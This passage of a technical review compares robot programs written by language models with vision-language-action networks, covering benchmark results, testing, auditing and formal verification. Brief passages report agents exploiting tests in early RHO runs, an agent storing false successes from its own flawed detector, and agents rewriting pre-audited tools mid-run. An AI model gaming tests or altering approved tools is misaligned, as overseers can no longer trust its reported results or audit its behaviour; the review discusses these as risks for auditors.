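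DeepSeek's programs did best on tasks that mostly required placing an object at calculated coordinates, while the neural network, π0, did best when the robot had to turn a hinge or pass something between its hands. The expert programs managed both of these movements, so they can be written as explicit steps, but those steps are hard to write. DeepSeek's programs also had a large advantage over π0 because they read each object's exact position and marked gripping points from the simulator, while π0 worked from camera images.

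### Programs that teach a network

A program that needs exact positions is of little use on a real robot, but it can still produce training data. RoboTwin 2.0 runs each program in many simulated scenes and records the camera images and arm movements. A network trained on the recordings never receives the exact positions the program used, so it has to learn to infer them from the images.

DeepSeek-V3 writes a new program from the task, a list of functions and some examples. The simulator runs the program ten times and logs the failures. A second model inspects the images and tries to identify the step that went wrong. DeepSeek-V3 then revises the code, up to five times. On ten tasks, first drafts succeeded 62.1% of the time. Feedback from the logs raised this to 66.7%, and adding the images raised it to 71.3%.

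The last gain is surprising because the model that inspects the images is often wrong. In a test on 101 failed runs and 29 successful ones, it labeled 61 of the failures as successes. It identified the faulty step in only 12 of the 40 failures it caught. On one of the ten tasks, handing over a block, success fell from 50% to 27% when its comments were added. The average gain from images may therefore be partly due to chance.

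Chen and colleagues also tested whether program-made recordings make networks more robust. They varied the clutter, lighting, surface textures, table height and wording of the instructions in the training scenes. On eight simulated tasks in varied scenes, π0 averaged 22.5% without extra training on the recordings, 24.9% with recordings from tidy scenes and 29.1% with recordings from varied ones. Another VLA, RDT, averaged 18.8%, 14.6% and 24.8% under the same three conditions. The variety seems to matter more than the extra demonstrations.

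The gains were larger on a real robot. With ten human demonstrations per task, RDT succeeded in 9.0% of trials on cluttered tables with unfamiliar backgrounds. Adding 1,000 simulated demonstrations raised this to 42.0%, and the simulated demonstrations alone gave 29.5%. The individual results are all multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 trials per task, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. On tidy tables with familiar backgrounds, the improvement was smaller, from 29.5% to 43.0%. The experiment didn't test RDT with more human demonstrations, so it doesn't show how many human demonstrations the simulated ones could replace.

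### A VLA as one function among others

*Harness VLA* joins the two approaches during the task itself. A coding agent controls the robot through a short fixed list of functions. Most are ordinary primitives, such as moving the hand to a point or opening the gripper. One of them, `vla_act`, hands control to a VLA for a brief period. The agent sends single commands instead of writing a full program, but a successful sequence looks much like one:

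```python
vla_act("grasp the black bowl", max_chunks=2)  # the network grips the bowl
move_to(above_plate)                           # position from current images
release()
```

The agent chooses the object, moves the hand near it and calls the vision-language-action model (VLA) to grasp it. The VLA therefore starts each attempt from a view that resembles those in its training data, even if the rest of the scene has changed. If the gripper closes on nothing, the agent backs off and tries again from another position.

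Before the test, the agent practises on one arrangement of each changed task, with as many resets as it needs. It saves the commands that worked, along with general notes about failures. During the test, it reuses the order of the commands but finds every object again in the current images.

The RLinf version of π0.5 alone succeeded in 50.0% of 800 LIBERO-PRO trials, which included longer tasks that CaP-X left out. The same VLA succeeded in 72.1% when a Codex agent directed it and 82.4% when Claude Code did. The paper's headline gain of 38.6 points is larger than this 32.4-point improvement because its baseline is RATS, a different system that scored 43.8% on fewer types of task.

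Results on LIBERO-PRO's Goal suite show what the planning and the practice each contribute. Each figure below is the percentage of 100 trials that succeeded, with Claude Code as the agent.

| Set-up | Instruction changed | Objects moved |
|---|---|---|
| VLA alone | 45 | 42 |
| Agent and VLA, no memory of practice | 79 | 31 |
| Agent and VLA, with memory | 87 | 87 |

Most of the gain on changed instructions comes from having an agent that reads them. When the objects move, the agent without memory does no better than the VLA alone, so the whole improvement comes from practice. In a separate test with Codex, switching off reasoning during the task cut success on changed Goal instructions from 77% to 15%, even though the agent still had its notes.

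The benefit varies between benchmarks. On RoboCasa365, adding a Codex agent raised RLDX-1's success rate on single steps from 60% to 92%, but only from 5% to 14% on unfamiliar multi-step tasks. On two-armed tasks from RoboTwin, the best agent raised a third VLA's success rate from 50.4% to 58.4% over 250 trials, a difference that chance would produce about 7% of the time. On the standard LIBERO tasks, which the VLA already did well, the agent made almost no difference.

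After every command, the simulated agent could read the benchmark's signal of whether the task was complete, an advantage that a real robot lacks. In the demonstrations on physical arms, a person had to judge success.

A faster version saves the best sequence for each task and replays it without an agent. This is close to a frozen program, though a vision-language model still locates the objects. It succeeded in 581 of 800 trials (72.6%), but that figure is optimistic because the team chose the best sequence for each task using the same trials it reported.

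### CaAP against VLAs

CaAP, released in November 2026, has an agent that writes code to call SAM 3, Molmo and ordinary movement functions, without a VLA. The code can select which movements to film for later inspection and stop when it detects a problem. In one run, the gripper closed almost completely where the edge of a bowl should have been. The program treated this as a missed grasp and returned control to the language model before lifting.

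Huang and colleagues tested these additions on 30 tasks with ten trials each. The basic agent succeeded 29.3% of the time. Letting the code stop itself raised this to 47.7%, filming selected movements raised it to 49.7%, and doing both raised it to 55.0%. Notes and reusable functions from earlier attempts brought it to 61.3%.

In the main comparison, CaAP attempted the six LIBERO-PRO combinations without practice. It reached the goal at some point in 53.9% of 3,000 trials, and the goal was still met at the end in 49.6%. Huang and colleagues compare the 53.9% with Continuous Reasoning's 43.6% and conclude that CaAP beats the strongest VLA they evaluated.

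That ranking depends on which VLAs are in the table. The RLinf version of π0.5, which the table omits, scored 56.2%, and *Harness VLA* also counts a success reached at any moment. By that standard, the best code policy without practice and the best VLA are about level. CaAP was also weak on changed instructions in the Goal suite, where it finished with 17.2% and PRTS scored 33.8%, so putting a language model in charge doesn't guarantee that the robot will follow a new instruction.

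Programs do better when the model can practice on a task first. After 15 attempts per task and about 19 more to choose among versions, frozen CaAP programs reached the goal in 73.1% of new trials. ASPIRE, with Claude Opus 5.5 writing the code, reached 98.9% after about 176 attempts per task.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

The table puts these results side by side, averaged over the same six combinations.

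| System | Success | Preparation | Information during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous Reasoning (VLA) | 43.6% | Demonstrations of the original tasks | Images and instruction |
| π0.5, RLinf version (VLA) | 56.2% | Demonstrations of LIBERO tasks | Images, instruction, robot state |
| CaAP, no practice | 53.9% | None on these tasks | Colour and depth images, SAM 3, Molmo |
| CaAP, frozen program | 73.1% | 34 attempts per changed task | Colour and depth images, vision networks |
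| Agent and VLA with Claude Code | 87.7% | The VLA's training, plus practice on each changed task | Colour and depth images, success signal |

No two rows of the table differ in only one respect, so it can't show whether code or a network is the better kind of policy. A depth camera lets a program measure distances that a VLA may have to infer from colour images. In Karel, the network that overtook the programs had a simpler design and also the same narrow view as the programs. A fair test would give both policies the same sensors, or at least report how each performs without depth data.

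Comparisons between programs and neural policies also need to account for the training behind the primitives that programs call. SAM 3, for example, learned to recognise objects from a vast number of images, and a program that calls it benefits from that training. *Harness VLA* handles this well when it compares a VLA with the same VLA under an agent, because the same network does the gripping in both.

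The most important difference may be that the frozen programs had practice on the changed tasks and the VLAs didn't. A fairer experiment would collect the same number of attempts on each changed task, then have one team use them to revise a program and another use them to train a VLA.

Computation can matter as much as the method. With the same DeepSeek model and a limit of 34 attempts per task, ASPIRE scored 45.2% and CaAP 73.1%. ASPIRE reached 98.9% with a stronger model and five times as many attempts, a gain larger than the gap between the two methods. The comparison should also include cost during the task. Each attempt by CaAP without practice took about 35 model calls and cost 13 cents, while its frozen programs made no model calls.

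Human labour is the hardest to equalise, because people contribute it at different stages, such as demonstrating tasks for a VLA or writing the primitives for a program. In RoboTwin 2.0, the programs also rely on gripping points and directions marked on each of 731 objects. All of this work could be measured in hours. One team could collect demonstrations and another could develop a program, using the same robot, cameras and number of working hours. A third group could then test both policies on arrangements that neither team had seen.

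## What can be checked by reading, testing or proving the code

People can check a program before it moves a robot by reading the code, testing it, or using a tool that proves something about every possible run. This is one of the main arguments for code policies, and success rates don't measure it. A short program from the Code as Policies paper shows how much each method can find.

### A loop that may never stop

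Liang and colleagues told Codex to keep moving a red block to the right, 5 cm at a time, for as long as it was left of a blue bowl. The prompt had no example of such a loop, but Codex wrote one. Slightly condensed, it reads:

```python
while get_pos("blue bowl")[0] > get_pos("red block")[0]:   # bowl further right?
    # pick up the block and put it down 5 cm to the right
    put_first_on_second("red block", get_pos("red block") + [0.05, 0])
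```

A careful reader can see that the loop has no limit on the number of moves and never checks whether a move worked. It also compares only left-right positions, so if the block and the bowl are in line, the arm may drop the block into the bowl on the way past.

A proof can cover every starting position at once. If the block starts $g$ centimetres left of the bowl and each move takes it exactly 5 cm, the remaining gap after $n$ moves is $g - 5n$. The loop ends when that is zero or less, which happens after

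$$n = \lceil g/5 \rceil$$

moves, meaning $g/5$ rounded up. From 22 cm, the gap shrinks to 17, 12, 7 and 2 cm, and the fifth move leaves the block 3 cm past the bowl's centre.

This proof holds only if `get_pos` returns the true positions, every grasp succeeds and the bowl stays where it is. If the gripper misses at random one time in five, the loop still ends, after 6.25 attempts on average. But if the block is too slippery to lift, or the detector mistakes a red sticker on the table for the block, the gap never shrinks and the arm keeps trying forever. A smaller error can end the loop too early. If the detector places the bowl 3 cm too far left, the program would stop with the block still 2 cm short.

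A tester could find the endless loop without a robot by replacing `put_first_on_second` with a dummy function that does nothing. With the dummy, the program would never finish. Limiting the loop to ten passes fixes this. A tool could then prove that the robot makes at most ten moves whatever the camera input, as long as each function call eventually returns. It could not prove that the block gets past the bowl, because that depends on the detector and the gripper.

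### What people understand when they read a policy

*Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (2021) provides the most direct evidence about human readers. It tested whether people could repair weak programs for the grid world Karel. A search algorithm, not a language model, had written the programs. Three people who could program but didn't know Karel's language had half an hour per program. They first changed up to five statements, then tried again with at most three changes. The table gives average scores, where 1 is perfect.

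| Task | Original program | Three edits | Five edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopOff | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Harvester | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

On average, three edits raised the score by 97% and five raised it by 125%, though most of the gain comes from FourCorner. The original FourCorner program was mainly a long string of right turns. One participant left the turns unchanged and built a loop at the end that runs four times, each time walking nine cells, placing a marker and turning right. This took three edits and earned a perfect score.

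The participants could watch each version run and see its score, so the study measured debugging with tests more than reading alone. It was also very small, and the programs involved no cameras, detectors or physical contact.

Predicting what a policy will do is a separate skill from repairing it. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, print a policy for MountainCar, a task in which a weak engine has to rock a car back and forth to get it up a hill. For position $x$ and velocity $v$, the policy computes three scores and takes the action with the highest:

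$$\begin{aligned}
\text{push left:} &\quad 0.969x - 30.830v + 0.575 \\
\text{no push:} &\quad -0.205x + 22.592v - 0.63 \\
\text{push right:} &\quad -0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054
\end{aligned}$$

Near the bottom of the valley, at $x = -0.5$, a car rolling left at $v = -0.01$ gets 0.40 for pushing left and 0.35 for pushing right, so it pushes left. At $v = 0.01$ it pushes right. This arithmetic is easy, but it takes more work to notice that the car pushes in whichever direction it is already moving and so builds up speed.

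Kohler and colleagues distinguish the effort of reproducing one decision from that of reading the whole policy. A deep decision tree can be quick to follow for one decision but too long to read in full. Because studies with people are expensive, they estimated both kinds of effort from computing time and file size. Across roughly 40,000 small policies, no type of policy offered the best balance of interpretability and performance on every task.

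Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, pointed out that researchers often promised interpretable programs without systematically evaluating their interpretability. In place of human readers, they used a language model to explain a program in English and a model to rebuild the program from that explanation, then scored how similarly the two programs behaved. Deliberately obscured programs scored lower, as they should, but the test measures how interpretable a program is to a language model rather than to people. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), which presents readable rules for scheduling jobs, leaves studies with people to future work.

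Studies of people predicting or repairing robot programs written by language models seem to be very rare. People plausibly understand such programs better than neural networks, but the evidence comes mostly from studies of simpler models, in which people found decision trees easier to understand than equations or networks. Readers of real code also rely on names and comments, which can mislead them, as Eureka's reversed "penalty" for fast spinning could.

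### Tests and their success checks

Developers can test a robot program much as they test other software. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes RoboEval, which runs a generated program from several starting states in a simplified simulation and checks the record of each run against rules about what must happen and when. *RoboCritics* (2026) instead examines the robot's motion, using checks designed with experts to flag problems such as collisions, excessive joint speeds and places where the arm could pinch someone. A language model then revises the program, and the user inspects and approves the corrections.

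A bad program can pass a test that defines success incorrectly. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports an audit that found 22 bugs in seven simulated benchmarks. One benchmark counted knocking a bottle off the table as placing it in a bin. After the auditors' corrections, one method's success rate on LIBERO-PRO's Spatial suite with changed instructions rose from 0.4% to 53.2%, moving it from last place to first. The comparisons of CaP-Agent0, RHO and π0.5 used the same suite, so some of their scores might change too.

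Tests that a model writes for itself can be worse. In one experiment, a coding agent had to build its own success detector and calibrated it on 16 attempts. Of the 699 successes the detector later reported, 91% were false. The agent stored these false successes in its memory as facts, and its final score was 4.6%, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% for two other runs with the same set-up.

Agents may also exploit a test, as some did in early RHO runs. Repeating a test in a deterministic simulator with every setting unchanged only reproduces the first run, so it gives no new evidence of reliability.

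### What a solver can prove

Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, proved a property of a driving program for the car-racing simulator TORCS. No language model wrote the program. Their method, PROPEL, alternates between improving a policy that is part program and part neural network, and finding a short program that imitates the result. In simplified form, one program controls the accelerator like this:

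```python
if -0.011 < track_position < 0.011:      # near the centre line
    accelerator = pid(rpm, target=0.45)
else:
    accelerator = pid(rpm, target=0.39)
```

The `pid` function adds three terms, based on how far the engine speed is from its target, how much that error has accumulated and how quickly the speed is changing. Their weights are 3.54, 0.03 and 53.39.

Verma and colleagues used Z3, a solver that searches for any combination of values that would break a stated property. If it establishes that none exists, the property holds for every input. The property here was that a steady engine speed prevents very large jumps in the accelerator:

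$$\sum_{i=k}^{k+5} |r_{i+1} - r_i| < 0.003 \;\Rightarrow\; |a_{k+1} - a_k| < 0.63,$$

where $r_i$ is the engine-speed reading at step $i$ and $a_i$ is the accelerator command. Z3 finished in 0.49 seconds.

In a short program like this, a person can also see where a jump could come from. Crossing the boundary at 0.011 changes the target by 0.06, which changes the first term by $3.54 \times 0.06 \approx 0.21$. The term for changing speed can add at most about $53.39 \times 0.003 \approx 0.16$.

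The guarantee is quite weak. The accelerator in TORCS runs from 0 to 1, and the property still allows it to jump by nearly two-thirds of that range. The property also doesn't cover steering or staying on the track. Depending on the track, 4% to 16% of PROPEL's training runs produced programs that crashed, compared with 24% to 92% of runs for the neural policies. Verma and colleagues describe their programs as easier to verify than these networks, but they don't report trying the same proof on a network, so there is nothing to compare the 0.49 seconds with.

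*Towards Reliable Code-as-Policies* (Ahn, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes NeSyRo, a system that writes robot programs with a language model and checks them with a solver. GPT-4o mini writes a specification of the task's goals and constraints, then the code. The solver, Z3, returns any violations of the specification for the model to fix.

NeSyRo then checks each step against what the robot has observed. A planner gives the step a 1 if its preconditions hold and a 0 if they don't, and a second language model estimates how plausible the step is. NeSyRo multiplies the two numbers. If the product is too low, it writes a small exploratory program, for example to find out whether a drawer is locked. It uses the answer to revise the code.

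The table gives success rates averaged over four types of simulated task. Lemur is an existing method that adds only the solver.

| Method | Some observations missing | All observations available |
|---|---|---|
| Code as Policies | 23.3% | 72.5% |
| Code as Policies with Lemur | 25.4% | 78.8% |
| NeSyRo | 62.9% | 86.3% |

The solver alone made almost no difference when observations were missing. A program can satisfy its specification and still try to open a drawer that turns out to be locked. NeSyRo's larger gains came from checking the facts before acting, and the planner contributed to this. Without the planner, NeSyRo's average in a separate simulated test fell from 61.9% to 44.3%.

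On a real robot arm with incomplete observations, NeSyRo succeeded in 57.5% of trials and Code as Policies in 10.6%. The number of irreversible actions fell from 53 to 7. But in tasks that required pressing a light switch, NeSyRo's success rate stayed at 20% even with complete information, mainly because the arm didn't press the switch accurately enough. People also had to define every skill's preconditions and effects in advance.

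Another weakness of this approach is that one model writes both the specification and the code. If it misunderstands the instruction, both can be wrong even though the code satisfies the specification. *When the World Is the Test Suite* cites a benchmark in which GPT-4o translated descriptions into formal planning problems. A planner could solve 94.4% of them, but only 24.8% matched the description's meaning. *No Free Checker* (2026) finds that two systems whose models write constraints for monitoring a robot don't check those constraints against what the task requires. Eureka at least compares its rewards with a separate measure of success.

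*MAGS* (2026) reduces this risk by having people audit the safety requirements and then freezing them. The system translates generated code into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and repairs whatever the verifier rejects. All 220 test programs eventually met their frozen requirements. Separate tests still found failures where the formal version had left out part of the intended behaviour.

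Proofs about plans have a similar limit, because picking up a block always works in a standard formal planning problem but may not on a real table. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026), a language model writes planning programs and proofs about them, and the proof checker Lean verifies the proofs. *An LLM-powered Natural-to-Robotic Language Translation Framework with Correctness Guarantees* (2025) describes a simpler safeguard, a small language of robot skills whose compiler rejects faulty programs before they reach the robot.

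### What makes a program hard to audit

Every line of the red-block loop depends on a function that may contain a neural network. `get_pos` uses a trained detector, and `put_first_on_second` can be a trained policy such as CLIPort. An auditor can read how the program uses these functions' outputs, but has to run tests to measure their errors.

Constants cause a different problem. A reader can see that PROPEL's program changes its target at 0.011, but can't tell from the code why it uses that value or what would happen if it used 0.02. When a search has fitted such numbers to one scene, as RHO did with its grasps for groceries, a reader may be unable to tell that they will fail in another.

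The amount of code also limits what a person can check by reading. A reader checking RHO's winning program would have to follow dozens of functions across several files. Agents that write code as they act produce far more. The four that finished Minecraft averaged one program every 35 seconds, much faster than a person could review them.

Some agents also rewrite the tools that an auditor would have approved. Qu and colleagues give their agents readable scripts for tasks such as grasping and calculating joint angles, and let the agents edit or replace any of them during a run. They describe this as

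$$p(\tau, h' \mid e, t, h) = p(h' \mid e, t, h)\; p(\tau \mid e, t, h'),$$

where $e$ is the robot, $t$ the task, $h$ the original set of tools, $h'$ the edited set and $\tau$ the resulting behaviour. An audit before the run covers $h$, but the robot acts under $h'$. Qu and colleagues see fixed tools as a restriction, because a robot that can use only those tools can make only some of the movements its joints allow. For an auditor, that restriction is useful, since it rules out some behaviour in advance.

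With a written reward, the auditor can read only the formula, and several different behaviours may earn a similar reward.

### Finding and fixing a fault

Despite these limits, developers can repair a specific part of a program. The RHO team traced hundreds of failed grocery trials to one faulty check. In a run by Qu and colleagues, a tool returned an empty result. The agent read the tool's script, fixed a bug in a helper function with one line of code, and then ran the tool successfully.

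Developers can then save the failed case as a regression test and run it after every later change. Weng proposes this to protect a program's old skills. A robot system called RPG works this way, keeping a revised program only if it passes a suite of practice tasks.

A neural policy has no equivalent line of code to edit. When a VLA reached for a bottle that was no longer there, researchers could probe it with altered scenes, but correcting it would usually require more training on different examples. That training can change the network's behaviour on any task, including those it already did well. Regression tests also work for networks, but a failed test doesn't identify which weights to change.

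Automatic repair provides partial evidence for this advantage. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes a study in which Claude Opus 5 revised programs for five simulated tasks. The revised programs succeeded in 52% of new trials when the reports on failed attempts covered each of the program's named skills, 36% when they covered each robot motion, and 25% when one report covered the whole attempt.

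In another, less encouraging study, a small model retried 252 failed programs up to five times and recovered 85.3% of them with advice chosen for the type of failure. Advice chosen for a different failure did just as well (86.1%), while retrying without advice recovered 68.3%. On one task, the standard advice was wrong and lowered recovery from 97.5% to 82.5%. Some apparent debugging may therefore be little more than retrying with a general hint. The advice came from fixed templates and included no record of the run, so a stronger model with detailed logs may well benefit more from an accurate diagnosis.

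### What can be verified about a neural controller

Tools can also prove properties of neural networks. Many small controllers consist of units that output $\max(0, z)$, where $z$ is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs plus a constant. If $z = 2x - 1$ and $x$ lies between 0 and 1, the output must also lie between 0 and 1. A verifier can compute such ranges layer by layer. If the final range is too wide to settle the question, the verifier splits the problem into cases according to which units have positive $z$. A network with $n$ units has up to $2^n$ cases, so 50 units allow about $10^{15}$. Verifiers can rule out many cases together, but larger networks generally take much more computation.

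Short programs are probably easier to verify than most networks, but published timings don't show how much easier. Kohler and colleagues point out that verifying a decision tree requires very different software from verifying a network, so a difference in speed may come from the software.

For a VLA, the property to be proved is also hard to state. A proof that the robot never picks up the wrong object would need a precise definition of which camera images show the right one. A narrower claim is easier to verify, such as that small changes in pixel brightness don't change the output much. A code policy has the same problem inside `get_pos`, but engineers can measure the detector's errors separately and prove properties of the rest of the program that hold for errors up to a given size.

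A few lines of code between the policy and the motors can cap a robot arm's speed or block movements outside a set area, without anyone having to verify the policy itself. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes safety rules of this kind that a solver checks. If the limiting code and the robot's position sensors work correctly, the limits apply equally to commands from a frozen program, a live agent or a VLA.
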